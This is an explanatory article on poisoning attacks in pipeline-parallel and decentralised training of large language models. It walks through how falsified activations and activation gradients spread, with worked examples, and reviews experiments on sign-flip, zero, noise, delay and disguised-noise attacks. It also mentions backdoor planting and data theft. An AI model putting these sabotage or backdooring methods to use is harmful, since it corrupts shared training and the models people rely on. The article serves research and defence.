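# Poisoning attacks on activations and gradients in pipeline-parallel and decentralised training of large models

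## What do participants send each other when a model is trained in a pipeline?

In a poisoning attack on pipeline-parallel training, an attacker tries to damage a neural network, or plant an unwanted behaviour in it, by falsifying the numbers that computers exchange while they train it together. Pipeline parallelism splits the network into consecutive groups of layers, called stages, and assigns each stage to a different machine. When the machines are in a data centre, one company usually controls them all. In decentralised training, they belong to independent participants who connect over the internet, and a malicious participant can attack by sending wrong numbers to its neighbours.

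The networks discussed here are mostly large language models, which predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Such a model is a stack of layers. Each layer transforms a list of numbers using its weights, the values that training adjusts. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model predicted a stretch of text. To lower it, the training software calculates, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. These rates of change form the gradient. The software then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

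### One batch through four stages

In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) split a one-billion-parameter Llama model into four stages of four layers each, which we use as an example here. Stages 1 to 4 perform the calculations f₁ to f₄, with weights θ₁ to θ₄.

Stage 1 takes a batch of text, computes h₁ = f₁(text; θ₁) and sends the result, called an activation, to stage 2. Stage 2 never receives the text. It computes h₂ = f₂(h₁; θ₂) and sends that to stage 3, and so on. These messages are large. In *SWARM Parallelism*, Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) tested models with 4,096 numbers per token on sequences of 512 tokens, so about 2.1 million numbers pass from one stage to the next for each sequence.

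Stage 4 produces the predictions, compares them with the real text and computes the loss L. Then the traffic reverses. Stage 4 calculates g₄ = ∂L/∂h₃, the rate at which the loss changes with each number in the activation it received, and sends this back to stage 3. That message is an activation gradient. Stage 3 puts it to two uses:

- g₃ = (∂f₃/∂h₂)ᵀ g₄, a new activation gradient, which goes back to stage 2;
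- w₃ = (∂f₃/∂θ₃)ᵀ g₄, the weight gradient, which concerns stage 3's own weights.

Stage 3 uses w₃ to update its weights. The simplest rule is θ₃ ← θ₃ − η·w₃, where η is a small step size. Practical systems use more elaborate rules that also start from w₃. Stages 2 and 1 repeat the procedure, and the next batch begins.

Both derivatives in those formulas depend on h₂. The whole update of stage 3 therefore depends on two messages from its neighbours, h₂ from stage 2 and g₄ from stage 4. A false value in either message affects θ₃ and spreads to other stages through h₃ or g₃.

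If the four machines processed one batch at a time, three of them would be idle at any moment. *GPipe* (2018), an open-source library for pipeline parallelism, divides each batch into smaller microbatches, so that stage 1 can start on the second microbatch while stage 2 works on the first.

### Copies as well as cuts

Data parallelism is the older and simpler way to divide training among workers. Each worker holds a complete copy of the model and processes different text. At the end of each step, the workers average their weight gradients, either through an exchange called All-Reduce or through a central server, and all apply the same update. They never exchange activations, because each worker runs the full forward and backward pass itself.

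The two methods combine into a grid. In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) ran most of their experiments on a grid of 8 replicas by 16 stages, or 128 workers, with a 16-layer Llama model of 0.6 billion parameters. Each worker held one layer, and seven others held the same layer with the same weights. (A model that small would fit on one modern graphics card; the grid was a test bed.) If each pipeline processes one microbatch, its workers send 15 activations forward and 15 activation gradients back, which makes 120 of each across the grid. Workers exchange weight gradients within sixteen groups, each made up of the eight workers that hold the same layer.

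| Message | Sender and receiver | What the receiver does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | A worker at one stage, to a worker at the next | Uses it as the input to its own layers |
| Activation gradient | A worker at one stage, to a worker at the stage before | Computes its weight gradient and the next activation gradient from it |
| Weight gradient | Each replica of a stage, to the other replicas of that stage | Averages it with the rest and updates the weights |

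Research on dishonest participants has mostly studied weight gradients (the last row), because these are all that participants send in federated learning, where many devices train copies of one model. The attacks covered here use the messages in the first two rows.

### Why decentralised projects split the model

Data parallelism would avoid most of these problems, but it requires every participant to store the entire model, its gradients and the optimiser's running statistics, and volunteers rarely have enough memory. Dolatabadi and colleagues give the example of a model with four billion parameters, modest by current standards, in which a single stage takes up about 18 GB of a graphics card's memory. Data parallelism also needs a lot of bandwidth. Ryabinin and colleagues point out that a model with one billion parameters has 2 GB of weight gradients at 16-bit precision, which every worker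 must send at each synchronisation.

Pipelines can also work over slow connections, especially when the model is large. If each layer is simplified to an n × n matrix, a stage's computation grows with n³ but the message it sends grows only with n², so communication takes up a smaller share of the time in larger models. Ryabinin and colleagues measured this effect over a 500 Mb/s link. With layers the size of those in the base version of BERT, a small early language model, the graphics processor was busy 18% of the time. With layers as wide as GPT-3's, it was busy 82% of the time, and still 60% after they added a delay of 100 milliseconds, roughly the delay between two continents.

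The SWARM system replaces the fixed pipeline with one that forms anew for every microbatch. Each stage has a pool of interchangeable workers. A program called a trainer takes a microbatch, looks up in a shared directory which workers currently serve stage 1, sends the data to one of them, collects the resulting activation and forwards it to a worker in stage 2. It repeats this through the last stage, then carries the activation gradients back through the stages. The routing is random in that no path is fixed beforehand, but trainers send more microbatches to faster workers, so a worker that needs half as long per microbatch receives twice as many. When a pool has accumulated enough weight gradients, its members average them and update their weights. Workers can leave, and newcomers download the current weights from others in the pool, so training continues as long as each stage has at least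 one live worker.

Ryabinin and colleagues trained a model with 1.01 billion parameters this way for about four weeks on 400 cheap cloud machines that the provider could withdraw at any time. Its learning curve resembled that of a conventional run on 128 much stronger processors. The test covered machines that fail but not machines that deliberately send false results, and the design has no check for such results. A trainer temporarily bans a worker that does not respond, but not one that responds promptly with nonsense. The routing rule might even send such a worker more microbatches, since a worker that skips the calculation and sends a ready-made vector would look fast.

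Where the trainers run also matters for security. In the original SWARM, they run on the participants' own machines. Dolatabadi and colleagues move them to machines under the project's control and trust them fully, so the project can inspect every message between stages there. Their laboratory, Pluralis Research, builds such networks, and its *SWARM Parallel with Asynchronous Updates* describes training over the internet with parts of the model on a changing pool of machines.

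### The attacker and the usual assumptions

The attacker in this literature controls a middle stage, or some of the replicas of one. It sees its own weights and the messages it receives, and it can send any message. Computer scientists call such a participant Byzantine, a term that also covers faulty machines. The attacker can falsify the activation it passes forward or the activation gradient it passes back. It can also alter its own weights and then compute correctly with them.

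Researchers disagree about how much else the attacker knows. *Position* (Lu, Dai and colleagues, ICML 2024) allows any stage between the first and the last to be malicious, and gives the attacker knowledge of the whole framework and most details of the training. Three members of the same team later called the freedom to control any stage unrealistically strong. In *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training* (Dai, Lu and Zhou, 2025), the attacker has only one stage, and must infer the rest of the architecture from that stage's layers and messages. The attacker of Ersoy and colleagues falls between these two. It has one middle stage, but also knows the public model from which training started and exactly which layers it will receive. Knowledge of the starting model is a reasonable assumption, since a project that hands out parts of a model to strangers can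 hardly keep the starting weights secret. An attacker that didn't know which layers it would receive could prepare for every possible stage, though this would take more work.

All of these studies assume that the attacker controls neither the first nor the last stage of the pipeline. Lu and colleagues trust these stages because the owner of the training data and labels runs them. Dolatabadi and colleagues consider that they need protection because they handle user data and compute the loss. Ersoy and colleagues exclude them because an attacker there could manipulate the text directly, which earlier research on poisoned data already covers. In practice, the assumption requires a project to run both stages itself or find somebody it trusts to do so.

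A further assumption is that fewer than half of the replicas of any stage are malicious. It has meaning only where a stage has replicas. Lu and colleagues describe a single pipeline, on the ground that most projects cannot afford more than one, and Ersoy and colleagues likewise give the attacker sole charge of its stage; there the malicious share of that stage is 100%. Dolatabadi and colleagues do rely on an honest majority, and they derive a condition under which random assignment produces it. With p stages of d replicas and b malicious workers in total, every stage has an honest majority with probability at least 1 − ε if

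b ≤ dp/2 − p·√((d/2)·ln(p/ε)).

For large pools, this condition tolerates many malicious workers, about a third of the total with 16 stages of 100 replicas and ε at 5%. For the 8 × 16 grid it guarantees nothing, because its right-hand side is negative (64 − 77). The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a direct calculation is fairer. If a quarter of the 128 workers are malicious and workers are assigned to stages at random, the probability that at least one stage receives four or more malicious workers, and so loses its honest majority, is above 80%. In their main experiments, Dolatabadi and colleagues instead placed exactly two or three malicious workers among the eight at each attacked stage. Their results therefore hold for a grid with an honest majority at every stage, and a small open project would need some way to ensure that.

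They also assume that malicious workers do not coordinate with one another and that every worker is honest during All-Reduce, when replicas average their weight gradients. Some tests relax the first assumption. A real attacker could cheat during All-Reduce too, but defences already exist for this step, known as robust aggregation, which use averaging rules that limit the influence of outlying values.

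### What the attacker may want

An untargeted attack is meant to slow training or make the finished model worse in general, which may be all that a saboteur or a competitor of the project wants. A targeted attack is meant to teach the model one chosen behaviour and leave everything else intact. The usual example is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as a particular word.

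These are the standard meanings, and Lu and colleagues follow them in the ICML paper. The preprint, *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (Lu, Dai and colleagues, 2023), reverses the two definitions, apparently by mistake, since the same passage later uses "untargeted" in the standard sense.

The distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks matters for defence because a targeted attack can succeed while the loss looks normal. An untargeted attack that works eventually shows up in the loss, even if nobody can tell which participant caused it.

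Free-riding differs from both in motive. The participant sends numbers that are stale or took little computation to produce, in order to collect a reward or a share in the model without doing the work, and any harm to training is a side effect. Data theft needs no tampering. Dai and colleagues showed this with a middle stage that did its job correctly while reconstructing private training text from the activations it received. During fine-tuning of the language model GPT2-XL, it reconstructed email addresses with 62% accuracy.

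## How does one corrupted message spread through the model?

The formula for weight gradients in the previous section also shows where a false message does its damage. For stage k, it is

wₖ = (∂fₖ/∂θₖ)ᵀ gₖ₊₁

where the first factor depends on the activation from stage k−1, and the second is the activation gradient from stage k+1.

If stage 2 of a four-stage pipeline sends a false activation, stages 3 and 4 work on wrong inputs, so their values of ∂fₖ/∂θₖ are wrong. The predictions, the loss and the activation gradients sent back are wrong too, so stages 1 and 2 get wrong weight gradients even though their own inputs were correct. If stage 2 instead sends a correct activation but a false activation gradient, only stage 1 gets wrong weight gradients, because stages 3 and 4 have already finished their calculations for this batch. In general, a false activation from an attacker at stage k can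 disturb the weight gradients of every stage, but a false activation gradient can disturb only those of the k−1 earlier stages.

The honest stages make no mistakes in any of this. They compute correct gradients for the wrong inputs.

### Three stages with one weight each

The smallest useful example has three stages that each multiply their input by a single weight: h₁ = θ₁x, h₂ = θ₂h₁ and y = θ₃h₂. The weights θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ are 1, 2 and 0.5, the input x is 1, the target is 2, and the loss is ½(y − 2)².

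In an honest pass, stage 1 sends 1, stage 2 sends 2 and stage 3 outputs y = 1, which gives a loss of 0.5. The derivative of the loss with respect to y is −1. Stage 3 multiplies this derivative by its input, 2, to get its weight gradient, −2, and by its weight, 0.5, to get the activation gradient for stage 2, −0.5. Stage 2 does the same with the gradient it receives, which gives a weight gradient of −0.5 and an activation gradient of −1 for stage 1. Stage 1's weight gradient is −1. All three weight gradients are negative, so all three weights should increase.

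In the forward attack, a malicious stage 2 sends an activation of −2 instead of 2, the same sign flip that Lu and colleagues applied to whole activation vectors. In the backward attack, it sends the correct activation but returns a gradient of +1 to stage 1 instead of −1. In both attacks, it follows the normal rule for updating its own weight.

| | Honest | Forward attack | Backward attack |
|---|---|---|---|
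| Loss on this pass | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight gradient, stage 1 | −1 | −3 | +1 |
| Weight gradient, stage 2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Weight gradient, stage 3 | −2 | +6 | −2 |
| Loss on the next honest pass, after one update with step size 0.1 | 0.09 | 2.60 | 0.25 |

Stage 3's gradient of +6 is correct for the input −2, because a negative weight turns a negative input into a positive output. The gradient is harmful only because the honest input is positive. After the forward attack, the next honest pass is five times worse than before any training. After the backward attack, the loss still falls because two of the three stages learned normally, but it falls more slowly.

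The limit on the backward attack's reach lasts only one step. On the next pass, stage 1 multiplies the input by 0.9 instead of 1.1, so later stages also receive an altered activation.

### What averaging removes

Averaging across replicas dilutes these errors. Suppose eight pipelines process the same example, and one has a malicious worker at stage 2. Under the forward attack, the average third-stage gradient is (7 × (−2) + 6)/8 = −1 instead of −2. Under the backward attack, the average first-stage gradient is (7 × (−1) + 1)/8 = −0.75 instead of −1. Both averages keep the correct sign. But all the replicas of a stage apply the same average, so the error also reaches the other pipelines. On the 8 × 16 grid from the previous section, one false activation slightly alters the next update of all 128 workers.

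Dolatabadi and colleagues derive a general bound for this dilution. If one of d replicas at stage s adds an error δ to its activation, the average weight gradient at that stage changes by at most (Gₛ/d)·‖δ‖. Gₛ is the product of the stage's sensitivity to its own weights and the factors by which later stages can enlarge an error. They conclude that early stages are usually more vulnerable because their errors pass through more stages, but this follows only if the later stages enlarge errors more than they shrink them. The bound also assumes small errors and covers only the attacker's own stage. In the scalar example, the gradient changes by 1 at that stage but by 8 at stage 3.

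Averaging across the eight replicas divides any error by eight, but an attacker can offset this by sending a larger value. In the backward attack, any value above 7 outweighs the seven honest replicas and reverses the sign of stage 1's average gradient. In the forward attack, stage 3's gradient for a received activation h is ½h² − 2h, so large activations have a roughly quadratic effect. Sending −4 is enough to make the average positive. Sending −20 produces a gradient of 240 and an average of about +28, to which the honest replicas contribute little.

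That squared growth is specific to the example. Language models normally use the cross-entropy loss, whose derivative with respect to each output score for a token lies between −1 and 1. Their layers also contain steps that rescale oversized activations.

### Residual connections and normalisation

The models here are transformers, in which each layer adds its result to its input through a residual connection. The layer calculates that result from a rescaled, or normalised, copy of its input. Llama models normalise by dividing each token's vector by the root mean square of its entries. In simplified form, a layer computes x + f(norm(x)). The model applies a last normalisation just before making its predictions.

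Suppose a malicious stage multiplies its activation by 100. The next layer normalises the activation, computes the same f as before, and adds the result to a vector that is 100 times too long. The same happens in later layers, so each layer's contribution shrinks to about a hundredth of its normal share. The gradients shrink too, because the derivative of the normalisation contains the same division. This pipeline then contributes very little to the averages, the opposite of what happened in the scalar example.

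Normalisation does not protect against a reversed sign, because norm(−x) = −norm(x). If the attacker sends zeros, normalisation can also make the activation gradients that return to earlier stages hundreds of times too large. The software adds a small constant ε under the square root to avoid dividing by zero, so the derivative at zero is 1/√ε, which is about 316 with the common setting ε = 10⁻⁵.

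Residual connections can also spread corruption in the backward pass. The derivative of x + f(norm(x)) includes the identity, so a false activation gradient has a direct path to every earlier stage and does not necessarily fade with distance.

Some evidence on these effects comes from research on silent data corruption, in which a defective processor produces a wrong number without raising an error. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) imitated such faults in two language models with about 130 million parameters by flipping random bits in 100,000 numbers at one place in one layer, at 1% of training steps. Errors in the output of a whole layer, the kind of number a pipeline stage sends onward, were among those that disturbed the loss most at first, but normalisation and later clean updates gradually damped them. Errors in the queries and keys, which determine how much each token draws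 on the others, barely moved the loss when they occurred but left the largest difference at the end of training.

The fading is only partly reassuring about attacks, because these models had about 99 clean steps for every corrupted one, while a malicious stage can falsify every message it sends. It can also tamper with the queries and keys inside its own layers and pass on the result.

### Gradient clipping and Adam

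Most training runs limit the size of each update by gradient clipping. If the norm (length) of the full gradient vector G exceeds a threshold τ, often 1, the software multiplies every gradient by τ/‖G‖, which shortens the vector without changing its direction. In the scalar example without replicas, clipping to length 1 turns the honest gradients (−1, −0.5, −2) into (−0.44, −0.22, −0.87) and those of the forward attack, (−3, −1.5, +6), into (−0.44, −0.22, +0.87). Clipping removes all of the attack's extra size, but the third weight still moves the wrong way, by as much as it would have moved the right way without the attack.

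Clipping after averaging doesn't restore the influence of the honest replicas either. When one worker in eight sends −20, the clipped average is about (−0.08, −0.04, +1.00). The third weight's update takes up nearly the whole permitted length, so the correct updates to the other two weights shrink.

An extreme value can also make the gradient norm overflow to infinity. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) point out in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that the clipping factor τ/‖G‖ is then zero, so the whole gradient vanishes. They experimented on a single graphics card, but they argue that in data-parallel training one replica could wipe out all the other replicas' work for a step this way. A malicious worker could presumably do so on purpose.

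After clipping comes the optimiser, usually Adam or its close variant AdamW. For each weight it keeps a running average m of the gradient g and another, v, of its square:

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g  
v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²  
θ ← θ − η·m/(√v + ε)

The constants are typical settings, and ε is again a small number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v cancels any constant factor in the gradient. If the backward attack keeps stage 1's average gradient at −0.75 instead of −1, m and √v both shrink by a quarter and the step stays the same. Real gradients vary from batch to batch, and this variation makes up much of √v, so the division compensates only partly. Still, it may help explain why reversing the activation gradients of a quarter of the replicas did little damage in the experiments of Dolatabadi and colleagues, who used AdamW with clipping throughout.

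If an attacker causes a single gradient spike of size S in Adam with clipping off, m jumps to 0.1S and √v to about 0.032S, so the step is about 3.2η however large S is. But m takes a few dozen steps to fade, and over that time the weight moves about 32η in the wrong direction. v fades far more slowly. If the spike was a thousand times the usual gradient, honest updates are at first about 32 times too small, and the spike's share of v takes almost 7,000 steps to fall to the normal level. In one run without clipping, Altenbernd and colleagues saw a single corrupted gradient push v to infinity, after which the affected weights stopped moving and training stalled. With clipping, training continued, but the loss had repeated bumps.

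How well a model recovers depends on how often the corruption recurs. Altenbernd and colleagues injected one kind of fault into the backward pass of a 60-million-parameter model for 1,000 steps. The final loss was 7.38 with faults in every step, 4.77 with faults in one step in ten, 4.33 with faults in one in a hundred, and 4.30 with faults in one in a thousand, the same as in the fault-free model.

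### Is the forward attack really worse?

In experiments by Dolatabadi and colleagues, tampering with activations did more harm than the same tampering with activation gradients in eight of twelve variants. They give two reasons: activations are orders of magnitude larger, so an attacker can make larger changes, and false activations reach more of the network.

The forward attack also reached further in the scalar example, where it changed all three weight gradients and the backward attack changed only one. This advantage is small when the attacker is late in the pipeline. Dolatabadi and colleagues kept the first stage and the last two honest, so in a 16-stage pipeline the attackers held stages 2 to 14. A false activation from any of these stages affects the gradients of all 16. A false activation gradient affects one stage if it comes from stage 2 and thirteen if it comes from stage 14, with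 an average of seven across the attackers' stages.

The small magnitude of activation gradients is a weaker explanation. They are small largely because the loss is an average over all the tokens in a batch, so changing one number at one token hardly affects it. If the project multiplied the loss by 1,000, every activation gradient would be 1,000 times larger, yet Adam would make practically the same updates (clipping aside). The relevant measure is the size of the error relative to the honest message, and reversing the sign is a 200% change both for activations sent forward and for gradients sent backward.

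For attacks of a fixed size, the argument instead suggests that tampering with gradients should do more harm, because a vector of ones is ordinary as an activation but enormous as an activation gradient. Gradient tampering did do more harm in four variants: constant ones, random values of about that size, added noise, and messages delayed by 100 steps. Neither reason easily explains the result for delayed messages, since an old gradient has an ordinary size and reaches no further than a new one.

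In hardware experiments by Altenbernd and colleagues, faults in the backward pass were far more damaging than faults in the forward pass, which mostly caused brief disturbances. In some runs with backward-pass faults, the gradient norm rose from its normal value of about 2 to between 100 and 10¹⁹, which never happened with forward-pass faults. Attacks show the opposite ranking, but the results are compatible because the corruption is different. A bit flip corrupts only a few numbers. Normalisation can limit the effect if they are activations, but a fault in the backward pass can corrupt a weight gradient directly. An attacker who replaces a whole activation vector leaves later stages no correct values in it to work with.

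### Steady errors and random ones

A small error that always points the same way does more damage than a random one of equal size. Suppose tampering adds 0.01 to a weight's gradient at each of 10,000 steps. With plain gradient descent and step size η, the errors move the weight by a total of 100η. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and move it by only about η. In practice, the honest gradient counteracts a steady push, and training settles where the two balance, some distance from where it would otherwise have ended.

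The convergence theorem of Dolatabadi and colleagues makes the same distinction. It covers gradient descent with momentum (a running average of past gradients), and splits the error in the gradient into a part of size at most ζ, which may always point the same way, and random noise with mean zero and variance at most σ². After T steps, the average squared norm of the true gradient, which would be zero at a perfect stopping point, is at most

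(L₀ − L\*)/(αT) + (C₂ζ² + Dσ²)/α,

where L₀ is the initial loss, L\* a lower limit on the loss, and α, C₂ and D are constants that depend on the training settings. More steps shrink only the first term. In the simplest case, without momentum, a smaller step size also shrinks the noise term, because D/α is proportional to η. The steady term stays, since C₂/α does not vanish as η becomes small. A project that lowers its step size towards the end of training, as most do, thus averages out more of the noise but keeps the bias. The theorem doesn't cover Adam, which the experiments used.

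Whether tampering acts as noise or bias also depends on which message the attacker alters. For a given batch, the backward pass is linear in the activation gradient, so adding zero-mean noise to that gradient produces zero-mean errors in the weight gradients of all earlier stages, at least before clipping and Adam. Replacing the gradient with random numbers, as Lu and colleagues did in their backward attack, is worse because it also removes the correct gradient.

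Random noise does more damage in the forward pass, where it can bias the gradient even if its mean is zero. If stage 2 in the scalar example sends 2 plus noise with mean zero and variance σ², stage 3's average gradient is −2 + σ²/2. Noise with a standard deviation of 2, as large as the message itself, makes the average gradient zero, and stronger noise reverses its sign. Training for more steps does not remove this bias, even though the corrupted activations still average to the correct value.

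Small accidental errors can also change the result of training. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, compared training on healthy machines with training on defective ones that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service. Most of the errors in the calculations and gradients were relatively small, yet they could still lead models to settle on different weights, and they sometimes caused spikes in the loss. Different weights are not necessarily worse, but an attacker who can choose the direction of the error is more likely to damage the model than a faulty chip is.

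## How much harm have tampered activations and gradients done in experiments?

Lu and colleagues carried out the first attack experiments on pipeline-parallel training. They fine-tuned existing language models, which means they trained them further on new text. The models were OPT (350 million parameters), GPT-2 (1.5 billion) and two sizes of Bloom (560 million and 7 billion). The text came from Wikipedia articles (WikiText-2), abstracts of scientific papers on arXiv, and web pages (OpenWebText). Each model ran in a single pipeline of six machines, so no honest replicas could dilute a false message.

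The forward attack reverses the sign of every number in an activation. The backward attack replaces an activation gradient with random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Lu and colleagues define the attack rate in the preprint as the share of training iterations in which the attacker tampers.

One experiment measured the damage in perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. After normal fine-tuning on OpenWebText, OPT had a perplexity of 41.38. With the forward attack in 70% of iterations, its perplexity was 3,578.41.

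Two sets of results from the paper together show how the forward attack's effect depends on its rate:

| Model and text | No attack | 30% of iterations | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M, arXiv | 22.61 | 20.90 | 601.92 | 1,383.81 |
| OPT-350M, OpenWebText | 41.38 | 38.30 | 3,563.56 | 3,578.41 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, arXiv | 35.34 | 28.89 | 185.11 | 843.38 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, OpenWebText | 53.41 | 988.80 | 2,435.17 | 3,226.01 |

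OPT trained on OpenWebText showed no visible harm when 30% of iterations were tampered with, but nearly the full harm at 50%. Somewhere between those rates, the honest iterations could no longer repair the damage from the tampered ones. GPT-2 trained on the same text was already past that point at 30%.

At 70%, perplexity rose by a factor of 8 to 87 in eleven of the twelve combinations of model, text and attack. The exception is OPT on WikiText-2, where the forward attack raised it only from 29.77 to 52.37. The text of the ICML paper reports damage of more than 200 times, but none of its results at this rate supports that. The results are the same in the preprint and the published version.

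The forward attack also harmed the larger Bloom-7B. When the attack was applied in half of the iterations, the model's perplexity rose from 59.06 to 818.43 on arXiv abstracts and from 102.94 to 3,077.24 on OpenWebText. The smaller Bloom's perplexity rose by a somewhat larger factor.

Lu and colleagues chose the forward attack for their later experiments because of its "greater impact". Their results support this for GPT-2, where the forward attack did more harm in all six comparisons (three datasets at two attack rates). For OPT, the backward attack was at least as harmful in all six, and sometimes far worse. At a 30% attack rate on OpenWebText, the backward attack raised perplexity to 355.31, while the forward attack had no effect. False activations reach more stages, as the previous section explained, but this didn't make the forward attack more harmful to OPT.

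### Why some attacked models beat the clean one

At an attack rate of 30%, seven of the twelve attacked models had a lower perplexity than the unattacked model. The largest improvement was for GPT-2 on WikiText-2, where perplexity was 40.05 without an attack and 25.45 with the backward attack.

Random gradients contain no useful information about Wikipedia, so a poor baseline is the likelier explanation. Lu and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning that the clean model trained for so long that it began to memorise its training text and got worse at predicting other text. Dropout, the usual protection, switches off random parts of the network during training so that the model cannot rely too much on any of them. According to the preprint, none of the experiments used dropout, because the defence under test compares two copies of the same layers and dropout would have made their results differ.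 The ICML paper gives the long training as the cause and does not mention dropout.

An occasional attack could then help by disturbing training much as dropout would, and by spoiling some of the iterations that the clean model spent memorising. The models trained under the defence also beat the clean ones, which fits this explanation.

The clean baseline was overfitted, which distorts the comparison at both rates. With 30% of iterations tampered with, the benefit of less overfitting hides some or all of the harm, so these results don't show that a model can tolerate that much tampering. At 70%, the baseline makes the damage look smaller than it was. The forward attack raised GPT-2's perplexity on WikiText-2 to 2,503.65, which is 63 times the clean result but 98 times the 25.45 that a well-trained GPT-2 could evidently reach or beat on this text.

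A fairer control would have been a clean model with dropout, or one whose training stopped when its perplexity on unseen text was lowest. Even without one, the results at 70% are convincing, since overfitting can hardly explain a perplexity in the thousands when the clean model, with the same settings, stayed below 60. The results at 30% are hard to use except for GPT-2 and OPT on OpenWebText, where some attacks clearly did damage despite the weak baseline.

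### Seven ways to falsify a message

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested a wider range of attacks, and did so in pre-training, where a model starts from random weights. Their main undefended runs trained the 0.6-billion-parameter Llama-3 model on the 8 × 16 grid described earlier, with text from C4, a large collection of web pages. An attacker could falsify either its activations or its activation gradients in one of seven ways:

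- **Constant values.** It sends the same number in every position, either all zeros or all ones, and does no computation.
- **Random values.** It sends numbers from the same normal distribution that Lu and colleagues used.
- **Scaling.** It multiplies the correct message by a fixed factor. The tests used −1, so for activations this is the forward attack of Lu and colleagues.
- **Random sign flips.** It reverses the sign of 1%, 10% or 30% of the numbers, chosen at random.
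- **Added noise.** It adds random numbers to the correct message.
- **Delay.** It sends its message from 100 steps earlier, which belongs to different text.
- **Disguised noise.** It sends μ + z·σ·ε, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the correct message, ε is random noise, and z is 1.28, 1.64 or 2.33. The numbers look ordinary, but almost everything specific to the current text is gone. Dolatabadi and colleagues adapted this from an attack on data-parallel training.

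Two of the eight workers at each attacked stage were malicious. The malicious workers became active a quarter at a time, in groups of six that started at different points after the first 1,000 steps. Dolatabadi and colleagues also tested a defence that monitors the messages for anomalies. The detection rates they report for it are all multiples of 1/24, so there were probably four groups and 24 attackers in total.

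Each attacker corrupts a whole pipeline, so six attackers placed at random among the 128 workers affect on average four or five of the eight pipelines. Because every batch passes through many workers, fewer than 5% of them can interfere with about half of the training data. If the earlier groups of attackers continued when new ones started, nearly every pipeline had an attacker by the end.

After 5,000 steps, a model without attackers had a validation loss (the loss on text held back from training) of 3.821. The attacked models ended as follows:

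| What the attacker sends | Loss with false activations | Loss with false activation gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 11.761 | 3.942 |
| Ones | 7.778 | 10.630 |
| Random values | 7.778 | 9.595 |
| Correct message with its sign reversed | 4.109 | 3.893 |
| Correct message with 1–30% of signs flipped | 4.567–4.670 | 3.933–3.994 |
| Correct message plus noise | 3.892 | 10.813 |
| Message from 100 steps earlier | 7.675 | 10.157 |
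| Disguised noise | 7.675–7.682 | 4.174–4.218 |

Counting each rate of sign flips and each strength of disguised noise as a separate variant, the model still predicted text fairly well in 13 of the 24 variants and collapsed in the other 11. No run ended between 4.7 and 7.6. The same gap appears in the results for two other datasets, FineWeb and OpenWebText.

### What a collapsed model still knows

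A loss of 11.76 is what a Llama 3 model would get by giving every token in its vocabulary the same probability. The loss in that case equals the natural logarithm of the vocabulary's size. Llama 3 has 128,256 tokens, and ln(128,256) is 11.762. The parameter counts that Dolatabadi and colleagues list for their Llama-3 models match a vocabulary of exactly this size, so the models that received zero activations were doing no better than guessing at random.

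The collapsed models with losses of about 7.7 did better than that. A loss of 7.675 is a perplexity of about 2,150, far below 128,256 but far above the clean model's 46. A model could plausibly reach this level by ignoring the preceding text and predicting each token according to its overall frequency.

The kinds of false activations that led to collapse support this explanation. All 7 of these variants sent ones, random numbers, old activations or disguised noise, which contain almost nothing about the current text. Later stages that receive such messages cannot learn which word comes next, but they can still learn that "the" is more common than "theorem". The 5 variants that did not cause a collapse used reversed signs, flipped signs or added noise, which leave some of the original information in the message.

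Zeros fit the same pattern, except that the final stage cannot even learn which tokens are common. The layers of a Llama model have no constant terms, so a layer that receives zeros also produces zeros, and the final stage then gives every token the same score, whatever its weights are.

Lu and colleagues' results appear to show the same plateau. On OpenWebText, OPT ended at a perplexity of 3,578.41 under the forward attack and 3,584.42 under the backward attack, both at 70%. On arXiv abstracts, it ended at 1,383.81 and 1,384.22. Two such different attacks are unlikely to have produced nearly identical results unless the models had ended in nearly the same state. The plateau may be lower on arXiv because scientific abstracts use a narrower range of words than web pages do.

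### Damaged weights or a disturbed test?

The results for false activations are hard to interpret because measuring validation loss requires a forward pass, which an attacker could also tamper with. Even an undamaged Llama model would have a loss of 11.76 if an attacker replaced its activations with zeros during validation. Dolatabadi and colleagues describe how they sampled the validation text but do not say whether the attackers were active while the model processed it.

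The exact match with blind guessing suggests that the attackers also tampered with the test. A model with badly damaged weights would not normally give all 128,256 tokens exactly the same score. If the attackers did tamper with the test, the losses for false activations combine lasting damage to the weights with a disturbance that would disappear once the project removed the attackers. The difference matters a lot to a project that plans to exclude malicious workers and continue from the current weights.

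Validation losses for false activation gradients don't have this problem. A validation pass has no backward step, so these losses measure only the weights. Gradients of ones, random gradients, noisy gradients and delayed gradients produced losses between 9.6 and 10.8, well above the plateau at 7.7. These models did worse than one that ignores the text entirely, so they must have been confidently predicting wrong tokens.

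Lasting damage can also leave the loss at the plateau. In another test without a defence, Dolatabadi and colleagues had the attackers send a running average of their own past messages, shifted towards a fixed target. When the attackers falsified gradients this way, the final loss was 7.777, almost the same as with activations of ones. Lu and colleagues plotted the training loss only for iterations without tampering. It stayed high when there was no defence, so at least some of the damage in their experiments was in the weights.

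### Why the same trick has different effects on gradients

Zeros are the most harmful false activations but among the least harmful false gradients. An attacker that sends back zero gradients only removes its pipeline's contribution to the gradients of earlier stages. The honest pipelines still supply a correct gradient, and Adam partly compensates for its smaller size.

The size of a tampered gradient matters more than its content. Oversized gradients outweigh the honest ones despite clipping, as the previous section showed, and random values led to a loss of 9.595. Disguised noise is just as random but close in size to the real gradient, and the loss stayed at about 4.2. On activations, the same two attacks produced final losses within 0.11 of each other, presumably because of normalisation.

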